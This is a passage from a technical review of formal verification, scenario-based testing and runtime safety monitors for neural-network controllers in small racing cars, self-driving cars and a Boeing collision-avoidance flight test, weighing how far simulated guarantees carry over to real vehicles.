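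Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway, but their experiment found no advantage for the verified controllers there. Controllers with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 covered runs (91 per cent), and those without one were safe in 45 of 50 (90 per cent). This doesn't make the proofs worthless, since a controller can be safe even if the verifier fails to prove it. The good results in the covered hallway are better evidence that the model was fairly accurate there.

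In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm mattered far more to safety than whether a controller had been verified. All six TD3 controllers were safe in nine runs out of ten. The two verified DDPG controllers did worse than the four unverified ones, and one of them crashed every time. The proof assumed perfect LiDAR readings, so it did not cover how a controller would respond to bad ones.

The team reproduced the problem in simulation by deleting five rays at random around the corner. Four controllers were then safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83 per cent of simulated runs. In the uncovered hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs. The order matches, although the team had chosen the fault pattern after seeing the crashes. The team still had no quick repair, because neither algorithm could train a controller that coped with the missing rays. A later study of runtime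 monitors, *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), simulated a car of this kind with three or five rays missing.

### Learning the sensor's faults from recorded runs

One response to an inaccurate sensor model is to add the observed faults to it and prove the property again. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, using 115 recorded runs of the same car. The recordings contained LiDAR scans but not the car's position, so they first had to estimate where the car was at each moment.

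They kept the original formula for a clean scan and trained a second network to predict which of the 21 rays would fail at each position. They set any ray it flagged to the maximum range, as if there were no wall. They also trained a small denoiser network to turn a faulty scan back into a clean one before the controller received it.

Larger fault models matched the recordings better. The smallest predicted every ray correctly in 61 per cent of scans, and the largest did so in all of them. The researchers tested the models on the recordings used to train them, because 115 runs were too few to set any aside for testing. For the proof, they used a medium-sized model with five layers of 100 neurons, which predicted every ray correctly in 87 per cent of scans.

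As a second check, they simulated all 12 original controllers with the learned faults but no denoiser, and compared the share of safe runs with the real results. The two differed by about 15 percentage points on average. They agreed reasonably well for the four controllers in the paper's main table, but an appendix shows a large error for one DDPG controller, which was safe in 88 per cent of simulated runs and only four of ten real ones. If the true rate were 88 per cent, the chance of four or fewer safe runs out of ten would be less than one in a thousand. Every version of the fault model made roughly the same mistake about this controller, so using a larger network did not fix it.

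Waite and colleagues then proved that one of the TD3 controllers, with the denoiser attached, gets around the first corner safely from anywhere in the 20-centimetre starting range. The verifier divided that range into 8,236 slices and took about three hours on each. That adds up to 2.8 years of computing time, although many slices ran in parallel.

This proof covers conditions much closer to those in the real hallway than the first one did. But it covers only the single pattern of missing rays that the fault model predicts for each position. In 13 per cent of the recorded scans, at least one ray differed from the prediction. The improved proof is also still at the simulation stage, although its fault model comes from real data. The researchers did not drive the car with the denoiser, and they list an experiment on a real platform as future work.

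(Waite and colleagues also write that the 2019 study verified all 12 controllers. Its published results show proofs for seven. Two of the four controllers in their main comparison, which they describe as already verified, are among those on which Verisig ran out of time.)

### Bounding the sensing error instead

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) measure how wrong the car's estimate of its own position and heading can be, then prove safety for every error up to that size. This newer approach avoids predicting individual faults.

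They find the limit with conformal prediction, the statistical method that some verifiers use on large networks. Suppose that engineers have N recorded runs. They note the largest error in each run and sort these N numbers from smallest to largest. The number at rank

(N + 1) × 0.95, rounded up

is a limit that a new run will respect from start to finish with at least 95 per cent probability, provided that the new run comes from the same source as the old ones. With 1,000 runs, it is the 951st number.

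Most of the error occurs near the corner, so a single limit for the whole track would be looser than necessary elsewhere. The team divides the track into up to nine regions, each with its own limit, and splits the permitted 5 per cent risk among them. Verisig then treats each limit as a worst case and computes every position the car could reach. In the better configurations, the car stays at least 20 centimetres from the walls during five seconds of driving. The neural network only estimates the car's position and heading relative to a planned path, and a simple rule then steers as far left or right as possible.

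The guarantee has two parts. The car certainly keeps its distance in the model if the errors stay within the limits, and the errors stay within the limits in at least 95 per cent of runs. The team generated its 4,000 runs in simulation and reports none with the physical car, so the 95 per cent figure applies only to further runs of the same simulation. A hallway with different surfaces would need new data.

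Collecting such data on a real car looks feasible. A 95 per cent limit requires at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of runs. Splitting the 5 per cent risk equally among nine regions raises the minimum to 179 runs through each region. Ivanov and colleagues made ten runs per controller in each version of the hallway, too few even for a single limit.

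### Choosing track tests for a self-driving car

A full-size self-driving car runs far too much software for Verisig to handle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used falsification instead, so they did not prove anything about the car. The formal part of their method is an exact description of the scenario and the safety property, which lets a program generate tests and judge them.

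The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The test site was GoMentum Station in California. The team went through seven steps:

1. They scanned the site with LiDAR and cameras and built a detailed copy of it in a driving simulator.
2. They described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for specifying a range of situations and the probability of each. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then continues. Three quantities vary: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).
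3. They wrote the safety property in a formal logic for statements about time. The distance between the car and the pedestrian must always exceed 2.5 metres.
4. VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain learned components, drew 1,294 cases at random from the Scenic description and ran them in the simulator. About 2 per cent broke the property.
5. The team plotted the results and chose seven cases. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three were safe but close to unsafe ones (M1 to M3), and two were safe with only safe cases around them (S1 and S2).
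6. They staged these cases at GoMentum with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform, for a total of 23 runs.
7. They compared the recordings with the simulations and looked for the causes of the failures.

The simulator made the search practical. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. If 2 per cent of cases are unsafe, a team that picks cases at random can expect to find one unsafe case in every 50 runs, or about ten hours of driving. The plots also showed no simple rule for which combinations were dangerous, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them.

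| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Runs that broke the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 |

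Of the eight runs based on unsafe simulated cases, five were unsafe on the track (62.5 per cent). Of the 15 based on safe cases, 14 were safe (93.3 per cent). In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy stood still, and hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The researchers attribute one other unsafe run to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. In the remaining four unsafe runs, Apollo's planning was at fault because it alternated between giving way and trying to pass.

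### What the 2.5-metre limit measures

The simulator measured distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, and the side is 0.95 metres from it. A measured distance of 2.4 metres breaks the property whether the pedestrian is straight ahead, 30 centimetres from the bumper, or beside the car, almost a metre and a half from the door.

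The team therefore sorted the six unsafe runs by watching the videos, and judged that some were not near-collisions. They could not have told this from the measured distances, because the car hit the dummy in a run with a smallest distance of 2.06 metres but missed it in two others where the distance fell to 1.94 and 1.58 metres.

A lower limit would not have solved the problem. The front corners of the car are 2.3 metres from its centre, so a limit much below 2.5 metres could have missed a collision there. Fremont and colleagues plan to measure the distance between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian instead. Five of the eight runs were counted as unsafe because they broke a cautious rule, but only one of them was a collision.

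### How much 23 runs can show

With so few runs, the percentages are very uncertain. If every run were independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 per cent for 5 out of 8 and 68 to 99.8 per cent for 14 out of 15. The difference between the two groups is still unlikely to be due to chance. If the simulated result were unrelated to the track result, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall in the group of eight less than 1 per cent of the time.

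But the runs were not independent. The eight runs in the first group repeat two cases, which came from the same cluster of failures in the plots. Every run used the same car, software, intersection and dummy. A quirk of any of these could have affected many runs at once, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

The track runs covered only seven simulated cases. Both unsafe cases led to at least one unsafe run, and four of the five safe cases led to none. The corresponding intervals are 16 to 100 per cent and 28 to 99.5 per cent. Even these intervals assume that the cases were a random sample, but the researchers picked them by eye. They also left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian starts after a long delay, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

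The most worrying result is M3, which was safe in simulation but produced a near miss on the track. Its minimum distance in simulation was 5.85 metres, the second largest of the seven cases. The team had classed M3 as marginal because its settings were close to those of failing cases, and that similarity was a better warning than the simulated distance.

A low rate of false confidence can still produce many failures, because safe cases are so common. In 1,000 random cases from this scenario, about 20 would be unsafe in simulation and 980 safe. At the rates seen on the track, the 20 would lead to about 12 unsafe runs and the 980 to about 65, so most real failures would come from cases that had passed in simulation. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, since ten of the 15 runs in the safe group used marginal cases, and the five runs of S1 and S2 had no failures. However, with only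 five runs, the confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 52 per cent, and one run of S1 came within 30 centimetres of breaking the property.

### When a simulated guarantee carries over

Engineers can measure how far a real trajectory departs from the simulated one, rather than comparing only outcomes. If the distance is always small enough, a property that holds with a large enough margin in simulation also holds in reality. This is called conformance. For example, if a proof shows that a modelled car stays at least 0.3 metres from every wall, and the real car always stays within 0.2 metres of the modelled path, the real car stays at least 0.1 metres from every wall.

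Real vehicles also run slightly early or late. The Skorokhod distance allows for this by letting one trajectory's clock run a little faster or slower to match the other. Two trajectories are within a distance ε if shifting the clock by at most ε seconds at any moment can keep their positions within ε metres of each other. A car that follows the right path one second late is at a distance of 1, and so is a car that is on time but strays one metre from the path at one point.

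Fremont and colleagues compared the car's real and simulated trajectories for the four runs with accurate position data. For each run, they extracted the pedestrian's actual timing from the recording and ran five new simulations with that timing. The average Skorokhod distances between the real run and its simulations were 5.05, 5.08, 5.85 and 10.88.

To carry the 2.5-metre property over to the track with ε = 5.05, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.55 metres from the pedestrian. This assumes that the simulated pedestrian moves exactly like the dummy and ignores the shift in time, which would increase the requirement. The simulated car came within six metres of the pedestrian in all seven chosen cases. With ε = 10.88, the requirement would be more than 13 metres. The streets at the site are about six metres wide, so a car that waited for the pedestrian to reach the far kerb and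 then drove past would fail such a test.

Conformance also requires an upper limit on the distance for every possible run, but these figures are averages from four runs. It also requires a guarantee in simulation that can carry over to the real car, and the 1,294 random cases were only a sample. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation was good enough to produce similar behaviour but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

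The team identified some causes of the difference. Apollo would not drive from the car's exact starting position in the simulator, so the researchers had to move it slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. In the original tests, a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, which added error. But part of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Five simulations with identical settings differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, so even a perfect copy of the street would not have made the trajectories match.

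The same reasoning applies to the racing car. The proof left a margin of 0.3 metres, but the model treats the car as a single point, so the car's body takes up part of that margin. When a verified controller hit a wall, the car's real path must have deviated from every path in the model by more than the remaining margin. The missing rays caused such large deviations because the controller responded to them by steering the wrong way, and the error grew with each new command.

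### Newer measurements of the gap

Recent work has measured the gap on physical cars more carefully, but most of it does not include a proof that could be applied to the real car. *R-CARLA* (2025) describes a racing simulator and compares it with laps by two real autonomous race cars, one of them an F1/10, on surfaces with different grip. The comparison used the lap time and the average and largest sideways error. Adapting the vehicle dynamics to each car reduced the differences by 42 per cent on average. This percentage is useful for choosing a simulator, but to check conformance an engineer would need to compare the remaining error in metres with the margin in the property.

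*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) divides the causes of the gap into sensing errors, computing delays, and physical effects such as vehicle dynamics. It recommends checking for a "performance flip", in which the controller that does better in simulation does worse on the real car. Waite and colleagues' learned LiDAR model produced one. In simulation, the DDPG controller was safe in 88 per cent of runs and the TD3 controller in 64 per cent. In the real hallway, the DDPG controller was safe in four runs out of ten and the TD3 controller in nine.

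Tools for generating scenarios have also advanced. Scenic requires users to spell out how a scenario unfolds, while the newer OpenSCENARIO DSL lets them state only what has to happen, such as one car overtaking another. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that turns such descriptions into simulations within minutes and checks that each simulation matches its description. The program makes it easier to search for cases, but it was tested only in simulation, so the paper does not show whether the cases would transfer to a track.

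Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies of the reality gap in automated driving and found that researchers rarely compare the outcomes that matter for safety. Although 132 studies directly compared simulation with real data, only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass or fail results or how often the automated system had to be switched off. Far more studies, 107, measured how closely simulated sensor data or detections matched real ones. But a more realistic image may not change how the car behaves, and a small timing error can determine whether it brakes soon enough.

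Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired tests that run the same system through the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, then count all four combinations of pass and fail. They also want separate figures for routine scenarios and for those close to the limit. The few results from GoMentum already allow such a count. Three of the eight runs from unsafe cases passed on the track, and one of the 15 runs from safe cases failed. The three passes are not clear false alarms, because other runs of the same two cases failed.

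A team with a closed-loop proof can run a stricter test by comparing the car's recorded position at every time step with the reachable set from the proof. A position outside the set shows that an assumption was broken, even if the car is nowhere near a wall, and knowing when the car first left the set helps engineers locate the cause. The comparison needs accurate position data, which the 2019 recordings lacked and which Fremont and colleagues obtained for only four of their 23 runs.

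## Runtime monitors with a trusted fallback, and their road tests

All the proofs described so far have to cover every situation before the vehicle sets off. Runtime assurance leaves the learned controller unproved and instead checks each plan it produces while the vehicle is moving. If a monitor can't show that a plan is safe, it switches to a trusted fallback. The monitor has to check only one plan in one situation at a time, so the size of the controller's network doesn't matter.

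Researchers also call such a monitor a safety filter or a shield. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in. A monitor that always used a safe fallback would be safe but useless, so the difficulty is to intervene rarely but never too late.

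### One control cycle

Much of the research on full-size cars comes from the Technical University of Munich. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff describe their monitor in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, reprints the article. In each cycle, the monitor goes through five steps:

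1. It receives a plan from the controller, which sets the car's path and speed for the next several seconds.
2. It computes every place that each other road user could occupy at each moment.
3. It checks whether the first stretch of the plan overlaps any of those places.
4. It looks for a fallback that starts where this stretch ends. The fallback has to avoid the same places and bring the car to a standstill somewhere it may safely stop, so not in the middle of a junction.
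5. If steps 3 and 4 both succeed in time, the car drives the first stretch and keeps the fallback in reserve. If not, the car continues with the last verified plan and its fallback.

The second step depends on which movements the monitor predicts for other road users. The Munich team predicts every movement that traffic rules permit. The predictions allow for another car braking hard or accelerating fully, but not for it reversing or changing into a lane for oncoming traffic. Koschi rejects allowing for every physically possible movement, because the car could then never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, which might swerve across. Koschi also rejects predicting only the most likely movement, because that would miss unusual ones.

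Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, give a formula for the places a road user could reach. If its position is p, its velocity is v and its acceleration is at most a, then after t seconds it is somewhere in a circle with

centre p + v × t and radius ½ × a × t²

With a = 5 m/s², the radius is 2.5 metres after one second, 22.5 metres after three and 62.5 metres after five. The monitor then removes the parts that are off the road or that the rules forbid, but the areas still soon become too large for an ordinary plan to avoid, so the monitor checks only the first stretch of the plan.

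The car won't follow its plan perfectly either. Althoff and Dolan compute every position their car could reach given sensor noise, rough road and gusts of wind. The 2020 proof applies to a car that follows its plan exactly, and only at separate moments in time. The article refers readers to a separate method for steering errors and the motion between those moments.

### Why the car stays safe from one cycle to the next

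The safety argument is an induction, which proves a first case and then shows that each case follows from the one before.

The car starts out parked in a safe place and stays there until the monitor has verified a plan and a fallback.

Suppose the car is following a verified plan. If the next plan passes the check, the car switches to it and has a new fallback. If the next plan fails, or the computer doesn't finish in time, the car still has the old fallback, which leads to a safe standstill. Either way, the car starts the next cycle with a verified fallback, so the same argument applies to every cycle of the journey.

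"Safe" here means only that the car doesn't collide with anyone who obeys the traffic rules, a property the researchers call legal safety. Another driver could still run into the car after it has stopped.

Althoff and Dolan list four assumptions behind such a guarantee. Each can fail in service.

| Assumption | Example of a breach |
| --- | --- |
| The sensors detect every relevant road user | Low sun hides a cyclist |
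| The models include everything the car and other road users might do | The car takes longer to stop on ice |
| The limits on sensor noise and disturbances are wide enough | A position reading is off by more than the limit |
| Other people obey the traffic rules until the monitor detects a violation | An oncoming car crosses the centre line |

The third assumption is stricter than it looks. For position and heading, Althoff and Dolan used a range that contains 99.7 per cent of readings if the noise is normally distributed. A sensor that takes 100 readings a second would produce about two readings outside that range in a 7.5-second manoeuvre, and each would breach the assumption.

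When the monitor detects that a road user has broken a rule, it stops assuming that they will follow that rule and searches for a new fallback. This is only a partial remedy, because the old fallback may no longer be safe and there may not be a new one.

### A stopping example

A wrong assumption about the road surface can undermine the guarantee even if all the software works. A car travelling at speed v, with a delay δ before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a stopping distance of

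v × δ + v² / (2 × a)

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the car travels 3 metres before the brakes act and 10 metres while braking, so it needs 13 metres to stop. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 m/s², it needs about 19.7 metres.

Suppose the monitor is configured for braking at 5 m/s² and approves a plan whose fallback stops the car just short of an obstacle 13 metres away. If the car can manage only 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. The induction is still mathematically valid, but the stored fallback fails because the car cannot brake as hard as the plan requires.

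Grip also affects how much distance a car must keep from the one in front. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and can brake equally hard, the car behind needs a gap of only 3 metres to cover its delay. If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² and the one behind can brake at only 3 m/s², the gap has to be about 9.7 metres.

The monitor can also plan a swerve. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, by Pek and Althoff, lists limits of 4 m/s² for braking and 8 m/s² for sideways acceleration, with a delay of 0.3 seconds for each. At 15 m/s, such a car needs about 32.6 metres to stop but only 18.5 metres to move into the next lane. Swerving therefore lets the monitor wait longer before it intervenes, provided that the other lane is free. But swerving depends on grip too, and the sharpest swerve in their tests reached 4.8 m/s² sideways,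 which would be impossible on a surface that allows only 3 m/s².

An operator could assume a braking deceleration of 3 m/s² in all weather. At 10 m/s, the car would then start braking for every obstacle almost 7 metres earlier than if it assumed 5 m/s², even on a dry road.

### What was real in each road study

The published studies differ in whether the monitor controlled a real car and whether the surrounding traffic was real.

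| Study | The car | Other road users | Amount | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Althoff and Dolan | Drove itself | Virtual | 27 double lane changes | 4.2 seconds for a manoeuvre of 7.5 seconds |
| Pek and Althoff, driving tests | Drove itself | Foam dummies or simulated | 127 experiments | 13 to 26 milliseconds in three reported cases |
| Pek and Althoff, replay | A person drove, and the monitor ran afterwards | Real, recorded | Four trips of 17 kilometres | About 36 milliseconds per check |
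| Koschi, joint article of 2020 | Simulated | Real, recorded | Two scenarios in the article and a third in its supplement | 177 milliseconds on average |

The monitor did not control a real car in real traffic in any of these studies. The first two studies provide evidence from staged driving, and the last two show how the monitor would have evaluated situations it could not influence.

### Test drives in a Cadillac and a BMW

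Althoff and Dolan's test drives, published in 2014, used a Cadillac SRX on a former steel production site in Pittsburgh. The car moved into the next lane and back at 7.5 m/s, 14 times over potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. At that speed, the 27 manoeuvres add up to about a kilometre and a half.

The obstacle in the Cadillac's lane and the two other vehicles were simulated, because a failure could otherwise have caused a real crash. In one version, the oncoming vehicle started at least 110 metres away, and the program approved the manoeuvre. In another, it started 85 to 95 metres away, and the program rejected the manoeuvre, leaving the car with an earlier plan to stop behind the obstacle. In a third, the oncoming vehicle left its lane after 5.9 seconds. The program then stopped assuming that the vehicle would stay in its lane, and verified that the car could brake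 to a standstill before the vehicle could reach it.

The program took 4.2 seconds to check the manoeuvre, which was fast enough for a plan made in advance but not for an emergency. Althoff and Dolan estimated that a car would need an answer within about 0.1 seconds if a child stepped into the street.

Pek and Althoff reduced the time to well below that in their tests with a BMW 7 Series. To show that the monitor could cope with any controller, they wrote a deliberately bad one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one test, it accelerated towards a foam car at about 10 m/s without reacting to it. The monitor's fallback took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car.

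In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the BMW's sensors detected a foam pedestrian at the roadside, and software simulated its movement into the lane. The researchers timed this movement so that the car had to swerve rather than brake.

The BMW stayed safe in all 127 experiments. These were not a random sample of traffic, and the researchers describe only three in detail. If they had been independent samples of one kind of situation, the result would put the failure rate below about 2.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The experiments are good evidence that a real car can carry out the planned fallbacks at up to about 14 m/s, but they provide much less evidence about the sensors, because some of the most important information came from software instead.

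### What the monitor would have done in Munich traffic

On 13 March 2019, a person drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between two BMW sites in and near Munich. Pek and Althoff later ran the monitor on the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and speed as the plan to check. They analysed the trip with the most interventions, in which 101 of the monitor's 6,157 checks failed (1.64 per cent). They examined each failure by hand.

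| Cause | Failed checks | The researchers' judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| The car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| The prediction left out right-of-way rules | 33 | Unnecessary |
| The solver failed to find a fallback that existed | 14 | Unnecessary |
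| Another vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | Unnecessary |

By this count, 54 of the 101 failures would have caused unnecessary interventions. The 18 cases of uncertain information are debatable, because the monitor was right to reject a plan it couldn't check, but the driver's actions may have been safe. If they were safe in all 18 cases, the total rises to 72.

Percentages of checks understate how frequent interventions would seem to a passenger. The monitor ran about four checks a second, and the longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds, or seven to eight checks. The 54 unnecessary failures must therefore have come from at least seven separate interventions, or roughly one every two and a half kilometres. Pek and Althoff point out that even the longest would have slowed the car by only 30 per cent, and they expect that passengers wouldn't have noticed it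 immediately.

The replay can't show what would have happened if the car had braked, because the drivers around it would have reacted and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. An automated car might also need fewer interventions than this driver, since the largest group of justified failures came from following too closely.

### Two recorded scenes with a simulated car

The 2020 article also uses traffic recorded from a BMW, but replaces the BMW with a simulated automated car. Its abstract says that the vehicle "executed only safe trajectories", which readers could easily mistake for a result from actual driving.

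In the first scene, the car's planned left turn crosses the path of an oncoming vehicle and a cyclist. For about three seconds the monitor can't verify the turn, so the fallback slows the car towards a stop before the junction. Once the cyclist has passed, the monitor verifies a new plan and the car turns.

In the second scene, a pedestrian looking at a phone walks into the road. The monitor had allowed for this only because the researchers had relaxed the rules for that pedestrian in advance. In service, the software would itself have to recognise which pedestrians were likely to step out, or treat all of them as if they might.

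The team repeated both scenes with three planners, including one that ignored all other road users, and the monitor kept the car safe with each. With the planner that ignored traffic, the car had to brake at up to 6 m/s² at the junction. In the pedestrian scene, it averaged 6.36 m/s with that planner, slightly faster than with the first planner (6.09 m/s). These results support the claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. A few recorded scenes are far too little evidence for the article's prediction of drastically fewer accidents.

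### A monitor on small racing cars

Musau and colleagues used F1/10 cars, like the one in the hallway tests. Their monitor predicts the positions the car could reach in the next second if its current command stays the same. If those positions overlap a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, the monitor hands control to a cautious program that steers towards the widest gap.

This design gives a weaker guarantee than the Munich one. It assumes that other cars keep their current speed and direction for the next second, instead of allowing for every legal movement. The researchers also didn't verify the fallback, so the induction has no plan proven safe to rely on.

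They compared three controllers in simulated races, with and without the monitor. Each controller drove 60 one-minute runs in each condition, covering different speeds, numbers of opponents and obstacles. These totals combine their published results.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, monitor on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network using camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
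| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The monitor helped the first two controllers a great deal, but the gap follower did worse with it. With the monitor on, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at 0.5 m/s with two opponents. It had none in that setting without the monitor. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell for this controller too, but their results don't support this. Overriding a controller that is already doing well can cause a crash if the fallback isn't safe.

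In later experiments, the researchers eliminated all collisions by making the monitor look much further ahead, which also meant that the fallback drove the car much more of the time. Even with the original one-second prediction, the monitor rejected 62 to 81 per cent of the neural network's commands at 1.5 m/s.

The collision results come from simulation, but the team also measured computing time on a physical car. With 25 milliseconds allowed for each check, the small onboard computer took about 10 milliseconds on average and missed at most 0.03 per cent of its deadlines. With only 10 milliseconds allowed, it missed up to 1.6 per cent. At 20 checks a second, that would be one late check about every three seconds. In the Munich design, a late check counts as failed, so the car falls back on a plan it has already verified.

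### The price of caution

A monitor switches to the fallback more often as its information gets worse. In Musau and colleagues' simulations, the neural network drove 80 per cent of the time when the monitor had the car's exact position and an exact model of its motion. The network's share fell to 63 per cent when the monitor allowed for a 20 per cent error in the model's parameters, and to 58 per cent when it also had to estimate the car's position from sensor data. With a 45 per cent error and an estimated position, the network drove less than 2 per cent of the time. Better sensors and models therefore let the learned controller do more of the driving and make the assumptions more likely to hold.

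Adding traffic rules also reduces unnecessary interventions. A third of the failed checks in the Munich replay happened because the prediction left out right of way and so included other vehicles turning across the car's path. Adding that rule would prevent many of these failures, but the guarantee would then also depend on other drivers giving way. Koschi and colleagues are right that leaving out a rule never makes the prediction unsafe, since the prediction then covers more movements than necessary. But each rule they add is another assumption that other drivers could break.

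Some of the limits are tight for real streets. In the BMW tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, a brisk walk. A child running after a ball would exceed this, and by the time the monitor detected the higher speed and could respond, the car might be too close to stop.

The fallback also relies on drivers behind the car to keep their distance. When the car brakes in its lane, Pek and Althoff's planner ignores the vehicles behind it because the law requires them to leave enough room. But people break this rule, and in Pek and Althoff's own recordings, their driver was too close to the vehicle ahead in 26 checks. An unnecessary stop could therefore cause a rear-end collision, even though the driver behind would be legally at fault.

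The monitor intervenes as late as it can so that it rarely disturbs the learned controller. This leaves little margin, so small errors in grip, timing or position matter more. An engineer can make the fallback start earlier or assume weaker brakes, then measure how many extra interventions this causes. Adding margin this way is easier than adding it to a proof about a whole network, because the monitor's limits are a few numbers with a physical meaning.

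### From research cars to production

BMW supported the test drives, and Pek worked in its motion planning group from 2015 to 2019. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a project with Ford to check planned movements while a vehicle is driving. The carmakers' involvement shows commercial interest, but it is not evidence that any car on sale uses a verified monitor.

Pek and Althoff write that authorities have to pass rules on the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers can certify the technique for series production. The 2020 article likewise names certification as the main obstacle to commercial success.

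If a manufacturer says that its cars have such a monitor, a buyer should ask for details that the label "formally verified" doesn't provide. These include which traffic rules the monitor assumes, what braking it assumes in rain and snow, and whether the fallback itself has a proof. They also include the number of interventions per thousand kilometres, how many were unnecessary, and how often the records show that an assumption was violated.

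## Flight tests and aviation approval

In the road studies, the other traffic was virtual, made of foam or recorded in advance. In 2021, Boeing and Collins Aerospace flew a learned collision avoidance planner under a runtime monitor, with a second real aeroplane as the intruder. Researchers from the two companies also analysed a network from the project with Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Few other projects have produced both a flight test and a formal analysis.

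### How Boeing trained the planner

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network that learned to steer around one other aircraft in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. It earned 100 points for staying at least 1,000 metres away and returning to its route, lost 10 for missing the route, and lost 100 for coming too close. Training took 100 million one-second steps, or about three years of simulated flying.

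The software runs the network repeatedly in the simplified simulation and turns the simulated flight into 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart. The aircraft's existing controller then follows the waypoints and corrects small errors. Computing a whole plan takes less than 60 milliseconds. The software uses waypoints because connecting the network directly to the controller was unreliable and caused oscillations.

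The team made the simulated aircraft less agile than the real one so that the real one could fly any plan the network produced. The simulated aircraft could turn at 3 degrees per second and slow down at 0.5 m/s², compared with 5 degrees per second and 0.8 m/s² for the real one. This precaution is sensible, but the team supported it with simulations and flights, not a proof. The training also assumed perfect information and an intruder that never reacts.

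The planner avoided the intruder and returned to its route in 98 per cent of 10,000 random simulated encounters. In most of the roughly 200 failures, the aircraft had started too close together. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the planner fails too often to be used without a monitor.

### The monitor and the flights

The planner flew on a Cessna 208 Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows how the parts fitted together:

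1. The intruder broadcasts its position by radio, and a detection system on the Caravan raises an alert.
2. The network and a separate backup planner each propose an avoidance plan.
3. Collins's monitor predicts the intruder's path and the Caravan's path under each plan.
4. The monitor assesses whether the Caravan would stay well clear of the intruder, then selects a plan.
5. The Caravan's flight software carries out the selected plan.

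The monitor relies on a correct prediction of the intruder's path. That prediction would be wrong if the intruder turned unexpectedly or broadcast the wrong position.

Cofer shows the monitor in four kinds of case: ordinary encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell, a deliberately defective network, and a request for a new plan to extend the period the monitor can assess. The defective network is the most informative case, like the deliberately bad controller in the BMW tests, because a good planner rarely triggers the monitor. The slides do not distinguish flown cases from simulated ones.

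Neither Cofer's slides nor Boeing's account gives the number of encounters flown or how often the monitor switched to the backup, so a reader cannot calculate a failure rate or tell how many interventions were unnecessary. Osipychev and colleagues leave the flight data to a separate publication and refer readers to a 2022 flight-test paper by Cofer and colleagues for the assurance methods. The slides and Boeing's account show that the arrangement worked on a real aircraft, but they are weak evidence of how reliable it is.

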